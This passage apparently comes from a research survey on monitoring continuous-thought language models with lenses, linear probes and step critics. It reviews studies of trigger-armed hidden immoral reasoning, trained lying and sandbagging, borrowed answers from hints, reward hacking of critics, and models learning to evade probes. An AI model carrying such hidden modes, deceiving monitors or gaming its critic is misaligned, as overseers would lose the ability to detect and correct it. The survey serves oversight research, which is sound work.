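The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, produces individual words rather than full descriptions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced it to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The lens applies a fixed linear map to an activation, and the map is based on how small changes in activations affect the model's later output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the map by discarding groups of activations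 that gave noisy results. Their version more reliably found the intermediate values a model used in its reasoning, which is closer to what a step grader needs. But *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* cites a case in which the J-lens suggested that a model was using a strategy, and interventions didn't support this.

The compute NLAs require is a further obstacle, though a smaller one for continuous thoughts. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 2,000-token solution would take about a million tokens, while describing Coconut's six thoughts would take about 3,000. Training takes a lot of compute in either case. For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

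Anthropic considers NLAs impractical for large-scale monitoring during training, but the need for tools that read internal states is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that the risk that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect activations directly.

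## Can probes check for more than a correct answer?

A probe estimates whether a hidden state has one property that the developer chose in advance, such as an intention to deceive or the use of a forbidden shortcut, without putting the state into words. A model can give the right answer even when its hidden state has one of these properties, so a probe could detect problems that outcome supervision misses.

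### How a linear probe works

Developers build a linear probe in four steps:

1. They run the model on many examples and save an activation h from each, such as the third continuous thought.
2. They label each example 1 if it has the property and 0 if it doesn't.
3. They fit a direction w and an offset b that give high probabilities to the examples labelled 1 and low ones to the rest.
4. They choose a threshold on held-out examples and flag any new case that scores above it.

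The probability is

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. Suppose h = (1.2, 0.5), w = (2, −1) and b = −0.4. The sum is 2.4 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.5, which gives p = 0.82. With a threshold of 0.9, the probe would not flag this case. To flag 1% of good cases, a developer can score 10,000 held-out good cases and set the threshold just below the 100th-highest score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set thresholds on one kind of data and tested on others, because a threshold tuned to the test data would make a probe look better than it is.

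A step critic can have the same form, but the critics for Coconut and Huginn learned from final answers, which don't show that the doubling rule in the circle problem is false. A probe could learn to distinguish that rule from the derivation if researchers labelled the thoughts by method, but such labels are hard to get without reading the thoughts.

For ordinary text, researchers often take the label from the instruction given to the model. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method. Researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then insert the same statement as its reply in both cases, so that only the instruction differs. They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe's input includes "The blue whale is the" but not the ending that makes the statement true or false. Researchers can't insert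 a matching continuous thought, because they don't know what vector to write. They can control only the prompt and the training.

### A continuous-thought model with a hidden mode

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) used that control to train a model that reasons immorally on cue. The training dataset, MoralChain, contains 12,000 short social scenarios, each with a moral and an immoral action. In one, Jack never repaid the $10,000 his friend lent him. He can give the friend $12,000, or say that he repaid the loan by donating the money to charity. For every scenario, GPT-4o wrote five steps of moral reasoning and five of immoral reasoning.

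Ramjee trained GPT-2 on these scenarios with Coconut's curriculum and added one or both of two trigger tokens to some prompts. Ramjee paired the arming trigger with immoral reasoning, and the two triggers together with both immoral reasoning and an immoral action. The release trigger alone had no effect.

| Condition | Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Action in training | Moral actions in the test |
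|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Moral | Moral | 94.2% |
| Control | Release | Moral | Moral | 93.8% |
| Armed | Arming | Immoral | Moral | 91.7% |
| Release | Both | Immoral | Immoral | 12.4% |

Ramjee counts a state as armed if adding the release trigger would lead to an immoral action, so no one has to interpret a vector to label it. An armed model acts almost exactly like the baseline. The test used 1,000 new scenarios and six continuous thoughts, and GPT-4o judged the actions.

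Ramjee trained a separate linear probe for each of the six thoughts to tell the release condition from the control condition, which lead to different actions. Ramjee then applied the probes unchanged to the armed and baseline conditions, which lead to nearly the same actions. The release trigger appears in both training conditions and in neither test condition, so the probes can't succeed by detecting it.

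| Thought | Accuracy, release or control | Accuracy, armed or baseline | ROC-AUC, armed or baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 89.4% | 0.951 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 84.7% | 0.922 |
| 3 | 95.1% | 78.3% | 0.874 |
| 4 | 93.4% | 71.2% | 0.803 |
| 5 | 91.2% | 64.8% | 0.724 |
| 6 | 88.7% | 58.3% | 0.651 |

The probe for the first thought transfers well, but the one for the sixth is not much better than guessing. Ramjee calls this pattern "plan then suppress", meaning that the model starts to reason immorally and then moves towards the moral action it has to produce. The vectors fit this description, as the cosine similarity between armed and baseline thoughts rises from 0.9952 at the first position to 0.9991 at the sixth, while the similarity between armed and release thoughts falls from 0.9987 to 0.9948. Averaging all six thoughts before probing lowered accuracy to 68.7%, so Ramjee recommends monitoring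 the earliest thoughts.

The decline may be less steep than the table suggests. Ramjee also gives the numbers of hits and false alarms, which imply an accuracy of 89.7% for the first thought and 74.0% for the sixth, where the table gives 58.3%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

### What the labels establish

The arming trigger appears in the positive examples for both training and testing, so the probe could have learned to detect a trace of it. If that trace fades from one thought to the next, it would produce the same decline.

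Some evidence counts against the simplest version of this explanation. The release trigger alone hardly changed the thoughts, which had a similarity of at least 0.9998 to the baseline. A token evidently doesn't leave a large trace just by being in the prompt, so the arming trigger's trace probably reflects something the model learned to do with it. But the model could have learned only to store the fact that the trigger was present, without any plan to deceive Jack's friend. Training the model with two different arming triggers, then fitting the probe on one and testing it on the other, would at least show whether the probe depends on a particular token.

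The experiment also doesn't establish that the thoughts cause the immoral action. Ramjee infers this from the difference between the control and release conditions, but the model can attend to both triggers in the prompt while it writes the action. Moving thoughts from a release run into a control run would test this directly. It is also unclear how well the armed model hides its reasoning. In the training examples with six thoughts, two written reasoning steps came before the action. The printed test outputs contain only actions, so a reader can't tell whether the armed model also wrote out immoral steps.

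Even if the probe does detect immoral reasoning, Ramjee trained that reasoning into the model. The arming trigger and immoral reasoning appeared together in 40% of the training examples, which strongly encouraged different representations of the two modes. The result is good evidence that a trained-in mode can leave a readable trace in continuous thoughts, but much weaker evidence about bad reasoning that arises without anyone intending it. Anthropic raised the same doubt in 2024 about its "sleeper agents", written-text models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Linear probes detected the misbehaviour with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, but the researchers suspected that it was so easy to detect partly because of how they had inserted the trigger.

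### Detecting a borrowed answer

Taking the answer from a hint is a more ordinary kind of bad reasoning. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, studied this in CODI and SIM-CoT models based on Llama 3.2 1B. They ran every problem twice, once with a sentence such as "I think the answer is 1020" and once without it. They labelled a case positive if adding the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one. The hint was always correct, so outcome supervision would reward every positive case.

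The models didn't rely on hints enough at first, and a hint lowered CODI's accuracy on GSM8K from 55.5% to 30.7%. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the models to use hints, after which CODI solved 54.4% of problems without a hint and 94.5% with one. They then trained probes on the activations at the answer tokens. They trained the mathematics probes on GSM8K and tested them on SVAMP, and trained the question-answering probes on everyday knowledge (ECQA) and tested them on social situations (SIQA).

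| Model | ROC-AUC on SVAMP | Change from GSM8K | ROC-AUC on SIQA | Change from ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 0.90 | −0.01 | 0.88 | −0.06 |
| Written reasoning | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| CODI | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.74 | −0.17 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.53 | −0.25 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task matters more than whether the reasoning is in words. The mathematics results support this, but on SIQA the probes for continuous-thought models lost far more accuracy than the other probes. SIM-CoT's stronger supervision didn't help.

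These probes relied mostly on the answer rather than the reasoning. Probes given only the continuous thoughts recovered part of the signal, and in mathematics they usually did better than a language model given a translation of the thoughts.

The labels also closely track problem difficulty. The fine-tuned models nearly always give the hinted answer, and the hint is always correct, so the hint changes the answer mainly on problems the model would otherwise get wrong. A probe could therefore score well just by recognising hard problems. A monitor that read only CODI's written output, which contains no reasoning, reached 0.81 on SVAMP, compared with the probe's 0.87. A stricter test would compare equally difficult cases in which the model did and didn't use the hint.

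### Do probes work on new kinds of cases?

Researchers have tested transfer much more thoroughly in ordinary language models, mainly with probes for deception. Natarajan's team used ten datasets of honest and deceptive replies from Gemma 2 9B. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had an ROC-AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The standard probe, trained on the honest and deceptive instructions, averaged only 0.689, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Picking the best instruction for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797, but this is an upper limit for their set of instructions, so a developer couldn't count on reaching it.

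Probe scores depend heavily on how similar the test cases are to the training cases. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), most probes scored above 0.95 on a new dataset where the honest and deceptive cases had identical answers but different instructions, as in training. The best probe scored 0.706 on role-play scenarios, where the answers differed.

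A probe can fail to transfer even when the activations contain the information it needs. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe on role-play with Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. They then trained new probes on examples from each test setting, using only the 100 directions in which the role-play activations varied most. These probes scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the information was available, but the original probe gave too much weight to features specific to role-play. When the researchers had a language model describe each direction and kept the 19 that seemed most general, the score on the second insider-trading test rose from 0.706 to 0.881, and the score on deliberate underperformance rose from 0.606 to 0.662.

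Training created the hidden mode in *Ulterior Motives*, so it is particularly relevant whether probes that detect instructed lies also detect trained ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide a behaviour, such as underperforming on mathematics questions in English. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on lies and on honest answers. A standard deception probe fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on trained ones, where 0.5 is chance. A probe that read the model's reply to a follow-up question, "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

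The labels in such experiments can also be wrong. A model trained to deny a fact might come to believe the denial, or might learn to repeat it without representing it as false. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of earlier models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They checked their own models by looking for the true belief in the written reasoning. A model that reasons entirely in continuous thoughts has no written reasoning to check, so researchers would have to rely on its behaviour, as Ramjee did with the release trigger.

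### Features that accompany the property

A probe can transfer well and still detect the wrong thing. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) had a perfect ROC-AUC on the other two. But the lies may have shared a template across subjects, and *Rift* notes that the probe may have learned that surface structure.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) controlled for wording in cases where a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. For Llama 3.3 70B, checking whether a reply denied knowledge separated lies from honest replies with a ROC-AUC of 0.916, without reading any activations. The researchers then compared only replies that read "I do not know the answer." On these, probes built from role-played liars did no better than random directions. A different probe, built by contrasting questions the model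 could answer with questions nobody could, separated lies from honest replies clearly on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on a fourth.

Recognising a dangerous request is also different from predicting a dangerous reply. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, which Llama refused. A probe for harmful requests scored the case 0.998, while a probe for unsafe replies scored it 0.069. Both were right, but using the first probe to monitor behaviour would have raised a false alarm. In another test, reply length alone gave a ROC-AUC of 0.995 on Llama. The probe for unsafe replies scored 0.973 in a stricter test that compared only harmful requests with one another.

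Continuous thoughts have no wording or length for a probe to detect by mistake, but the probe can still detect a feature of the prompt instead of its target. That feature may be the arming trigger in Ramjee's experiment and the difficulty of the problem in the hint experiment. The same controls would work here, namely comparing the probe with random directions, comparing it with a monitor that sees only the text, and testing it on cases where the suspected feature stays constant.

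The first thoughts also may not be the best place to look in every model. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tracked signs of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) during written reasoning. The signal was strongest early in the reasoning for Llama 3.1 8B and late for Qwen2.5 7B. Their probes learned to separate a model fine-tuned on reward hacking from one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, so part of the signal may come from the fine-tuning itself.

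### When bad cases are rare

Suppose a probe catches 95% of bad cases and flags 1% of good ones, and one case in 1,000 is bad. Among 100,000 cases, 100 are bad and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 good cases. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9%. In general,

share of alarms that are right = π · s / (π · s + (1 − π) · f)

where π is the share of cases that are bad, s is the share of bad cases the probe catches and f is the share of good cases it flags. Catching every bad case would hardly change the result. Flagging only 0.1% of good cases would make about 49% of the alarms right.

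Ramjee's probe for the first thought caught 887 of 1,000 armed cases and flagged 94 of 1,000 baseline cases. If one case in 1,000 were armed, more than 99% of its alarms would be false. A stricter threshold would reduce these, but Ramjee doesn't report how many armed cases the probe would still catch. Al Zami and colleagues tested six detectors on four ordinary language models, with thresholds set to flag only 1% of honest answers. None of the detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

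A threshold that flags 1% of good cases in one setting may also perform differently in another. One probe that Al Zami's team tested was good at ranking lies about hazardous knowledge above honest answers, but it caught none of those lies at a threshold set on ordinary instructions. Simple coding mistakes can matter as much. Cooney's team re-examined an influential deception probe that had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of good cases. After they corrected an error in the code that set the threshold, the probe caught 73.2%.

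Developers can tolerate more false alarms if a second check removes most of them. Kramár and colleagues built a system that uses a probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and sends uncertain cases to a language model. The system sent about 8% of requests to the language model and made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. In the example with 1,094 alarms, suppose a second check confirmed 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms. That would leave about 86 real cases and 50 false alarms, so 63% of the remaining alarms would be correct. This works only if the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the probe.

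A language model can read a suspicious request but not a suspicious continuous thought. A developer can avoid having to read the thought by running the problem again without the suspected hint, as Ferreira's team did to make its labels, but has to know which part of the prompt to remove.

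## What happens when a model is trained against its critic or probe?

A critic or probe is accurate mainly on the kinds of states in its training data. If a developer trains the model to get higher scores, the model moves towards states that score well, including some that the critic or probe overrates. This is over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse.

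Suppose a model produces 1,000 kinds of intermediate state equally often, all with a true value of 0.5. The critic scores 990 of them correctly and gives the other ten 0.9, so its average error is only 0.004. Training the model to get high scores then shifts its output until nearly all its states are of those ten kinds. The critic's average error is now nearly 0.4, although the critic hasn't changed.

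Readable steps have the same problem. LSRL's grader sometimes overrated arithmetic with mismatched units, but Ren could find the mistake by reading the text. Nobody can spot nonsense in a high-scoring continuous thought by reading it. Training may also change how the model represents information, so a critic that reads hidden states can become inaccurate even if the model hasn't found a way to exploit it.

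### A video generator that stopped moving

In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) measured over-optimisation of a critic for noisy latents. They used Wan2.1, a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters, and a critic that read the generator's internal features. They froze the critic's scoring layers and trained the generator to raise the score. An extra loss on real videos kept the generator close to its original behaviour.

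| Measure | Before training | After 500 updates | After 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's score during training | 0.636 | 0.673 | 0.742 |
| Test videos with clear motion | 68.1% | 54.2% | 27.8% |
| Image quality | 67.9 | 67.1 | 64.2 |
| Average score of real latents | 0.551 | 0.554 | 0.540 |
| Average score of generated latents | 0.666 | 0.753 | 0.781 |

The generator raised its score while making more and more videos that barely moved. A separate measure of the subject's consistency between frames also rose, from 96.4 to 97.6, because a still subject is easy to keep consistent. The scores of real latents hardly changed, so the critic's errors were mainly on the new states that training had produced. Without the extra loss, the score approached 0.95 within about 20 updates, and the videos had collapsed by update 100.

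Su and colleagues give several reasons why this happens so quickly in latent space. Tiny changes to a latent can move the score, whereas a change to text must replace whole tokens. The generator's latents go to the critic without passing through a decoder, and the critic's gradient reaches the generator through a single denoising step. The damage is also easy to miss because developers don't normally decode noisy latents.

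The team also built critics on four different layers of the generator and counted how many updates each lasted before fewer than 30% of videos had clear motion. The counts were 850, 510, 420 and 290. Critics lasted longer when their scores correlated better with image quality on generated videos (0.54, 0.43, 0.41 and 0.37, in the same order). Accuracy on held-out preference pairs predicted this less well, since the least accurate critic outlasted one that was three points better. Four critics are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests caution about figures like the registers' 68.3%, which also comes from dataset images.

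### How strongly each use pushes the model

A critic's errors matter more when the developer's use of its scores puts more pressure on the model. For example, a critic might overrate a harmful state that the model reaches once in 10,000 attempts.

- Logging the score doesn't change how often the state occurs. The only harm is a misleading record, unless people use that record to decide which version of the model to keep.
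- Selecting the best of N samples can make the state at most N times as frequent. With 16 samples, it appears in no more than 0.16% of the chosen outputs. The accept-reject sampling used with Huginn can weaken the selection further.
- Policy-gradient training, such as GRPO, changes the model and then samples from it again, so small effects build up. If each update raised the odds of the state by 10%, it would account for 58% of attempts after 100 updates. However, the model has to sample the state before training can reinforce it.
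- Following the critic's gradient doesn't require the model to find the state by chance, because the gradient points towards higher scores directly. If the critic has an error of 0.01 per unit in each of 10,000 dimensions, moving one unit in a random direction typically changes the score by about 0.01. Moving one unit in the direction where all the errors add up raises it by 1.

Feng and colleagues compared the last two uses on the image generator FLUX.1-dev. ReFL trains the generator by passing the gradient of HPSv3 back through the image, while Flow-GRPO uses only the HPSv3 score. CLIP-IQA and MUSIQ are automatic measures of picture quality that were not used in training.

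| Training | HPSv3 | CLIP-IQA | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.89 | 0.669 | 72.9 |
| ReFL | 12.00 | 0.428 | 56.8 |
| Flow-GRPO | 12.06 | 0.697 | 75.9 |
| Gradient of the latent registers | 12.38 | 0.648 | 74.4 |

ReFL and Flow-GRPO did equally well on HPSv3, but the other measures show that ReFL badly damaged the images. The same imperfect score can therefore do very different amounts of harm depending on how a developer uses it. ReFL's failure isn't direct evidence about step critics, because ReFL optimises a scorer of finished images.

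Following a gradient doesn't always cause such damage. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, using ReFL to optimize ImageReward raised that score from 1.18 to 1.68, and CLIP-IQA also rose slightly. The registers are the only step critic in the table, and following their gradient lowered CLIP-IQA by only 0.021 on FLUX and raised it on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Each push from the registers is only a fraction of the generator's own step. Because the registers take their features from a frozen copy of the generator, training can't change those features, although it could in Su's experiment.

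### Penalties for leaving the original model

The most common remedy is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original model's:

objective = average score − β · KL(trained model, original model)

The best solution to this objective gives an output x the probability

p(x) ∝ p_original(x) · exp(score(x) / β)

If two pictures are equally probable at first and β = 0.1, the one that scores 0.2 higher becomes e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the other, even if its higher score is a mistake. The penalty limits the effect of the critic's errors, but it also limits what the model can learn from correct scores.

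*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tried to avoid this trade-off by penalising only suspicious images. It compared each image's rank on the training reward with its rank on two other scorers, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. An image that beat 90% of its batch on the training reward but an average of only 40% on the other two had a suspicion score of 0.5. GARDO applied the penalty to roughly the most suspicious 10% of images. It also regularly replaced the original model in the penalty with a recent copy of the model being trained, and gave extra credit to good images that differed from others for the same prompt.

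The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's reward for 2,000 steps.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO with a penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO reached the same GenEval score as unpenalised GRPO and kept most of the picture quality, though HPSv3 still fell slightly. Without the credit for diversity, HPSv3 was only 8.61. GARDO also reports gains on ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, but these are weaker evidence because it used both to decide which images to penalise.

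Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found that a KL penalty mainly delays over-optimisation. Their models showed similar faults with and without the penalty once they reached similar rewards. Experiments by He with a different training algorithm, DiffusionNFT, support this only in part. With a penalty, GenEval rose from 0.72 after 400 steps to 0.90 after 1,200, while HPSv3, which measures picture quality, fell from 11.51 to 10.04. Without a penalty, HPSv3 was 5.66 at a GenEval score of 0.94, so the penalty seems to have protected picture quality as well as slowing training. It did much less for diversity, which fell from 21.8 to 13.7 with the penalty and to 11.8 without it.

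### Rewarding gains and refreshing the critic

Rewarding the model for changes in the critic's score, as in reward shaping, also limits how much it can gain from the critic's errors. If the critic overrates certain states by 0.3, a model that stays in them for ten steps gets 3 extra reward when each step is rewarded with the full score, but only 0.3 when each step is rewarded with the change in score. The model still keeps that 0.3 if it ends in an overrated state.

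*Explore or Converge?* (2026) argues that giving every denoising step the same final reward encourages shortcuts, such as repetitive structures and a loss of variety. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO's steadier training fits this argument, but a model can train steadily and still exploit its scorer.

Refreshing the critic trains it directly on the new states. In CoRe, the critic takes ten training steps on newly generated videos before each update to the generator. This wasn't enough on its own, and in one run the share of videos with motion rose to 89.7% and then fell to 19.4%. The generator was trained toward a fixed score of 0.9, which the refreshed critic hardly ever gave, so training kept pushing the generator.

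Su's team replaced the fixed target with a relative one:

loss = max(0, score of a real latent − score of the generated latent)

The push stops when the generated latent scores as high as a real one for the same prompt at the same noise level, which happened in 44% of updates. In a comparison from the same starting point, 69.4% of videos had motion with this relative target and 56.9% with the fixed one. The full method also trains the critic to tell good real videos from bad ones, so that the critic doesn't just learn to recognise generated videos. In addition, the method pulls the generator's features towards those of good real videos.

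In the main results, the full method averages 84.1 on six quality measures, compared with 81.4 for the original generator. But two runs in the paper's complete listing average only 81.0 and 81.4, so the evidence that CoRe prevents collapse is stronger than the evidence that it improves the videos.

Keeping the critic up to date also can't correct a flawed final reward. Liang and colleagues trained their critic alongside the generator, so it kept learning to predict the reward from the generator's current latents. When they used GenEval as the only reward, the generator produced pictures with the right objects but missing backgrounds, because GenEval doesn't check backgrounds. Adding a human-preference scorer as another reward reduced and delayed the problem, but it returned with enough training, so they recommend stopping early.

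### Measures kept out of training

Stopping early requires a measure that shows when quality starts to fall. The training score can't show this, so developers need another measure that isn't used in training and can detect the kind of damage that occurs.

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies preference mode collapse, in which a generator keeps making attractive images but they all start to look alike. Picture-quality scores don't detect this damage. The researchers trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS-v2.1, which gives higher scores to smooth, glossy pictures, and compared Flow-GRPO with their own method, D²-Align.

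| Measure | Before training | Flow-GRPO | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 (training score) | 0.310 | 0.367 | 0.343 |
| Q-Align (picture quality) | 4.922 | 4.969 | 4.969 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.517 | 0.636 |
| Coverage of artistic styles | 0.179 | 0.044 | 0.253 |
| Similarity between faces (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Variation in tone | 0.408 | 0.168 | 0.412 |

Style coverage is an estimate of how much of a large painting collection a generator could match, divided by the same estimate for real paintings. Each generated picture is matched with the most similar painting in the collection. Flow-GRPO lost three-quarters of its style coverage, while its Q-Align score, which was not a training target, rose. Human evaluators also noticed the loss. When 20 of them chose which of five models best showed the requested variety in tone, they picked Flow-GRPO 7.7% of the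 time and the untrained model 26.7%.

This qualifies Flow-GRPO's good result in the comparison with ReFL. Feng's team used a different scorer, so the same collapse may not have occurred, but CLIP-IQA and MUSIQ wouldn't have detected it if it had.

D²-Align tries to correct the scorer's bias. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding "realistic" to a prompt lowered the score of an overly glossy picture. Their method learns a similar shift in the scorer's representation of the prompt and uses the shifted score for training. They trained the generator for only 20 steps, compared with 300 for Flow-GRPO, so some of the preserved variety may come from training less. In a fairer test, they added the correction to another method, DanceGRPO, without changing its other settings. Style coverage rose from 0.130 to 0.205, and the HPS-v2.1 score fell from 0.361 to 0.319.

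A developer who trains continuous thoughts could keep a causal test as the separate measure, for example by replacing the thoughts and checking whether the answer changes. This test doesn't require anyone to read the thoughts, but it wouldn't be an independent check on a method like SUBLAT, which already rewards the effect of such replacements.

### Probe scores in training

A probe can also lose its value as an independent check if its score is part of the training objective. Experiments with probe-based training, including those in *Features as Rewards* (2026) and *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025), suggest that probe scores can be useful training signals and that detection sometimes still works after training. But models can also learn to evade the probe.

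A probe can stay accurate through training that isn't directed against it. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) found that a probe fitted before reinforcement learning could still read the truth from a model that had learned to bluff on a logic task. Developers can't assume this, so they need to test a probe on new labelled cases after each round of training. For continuous thoughts, they would need to construct those cases again each time.
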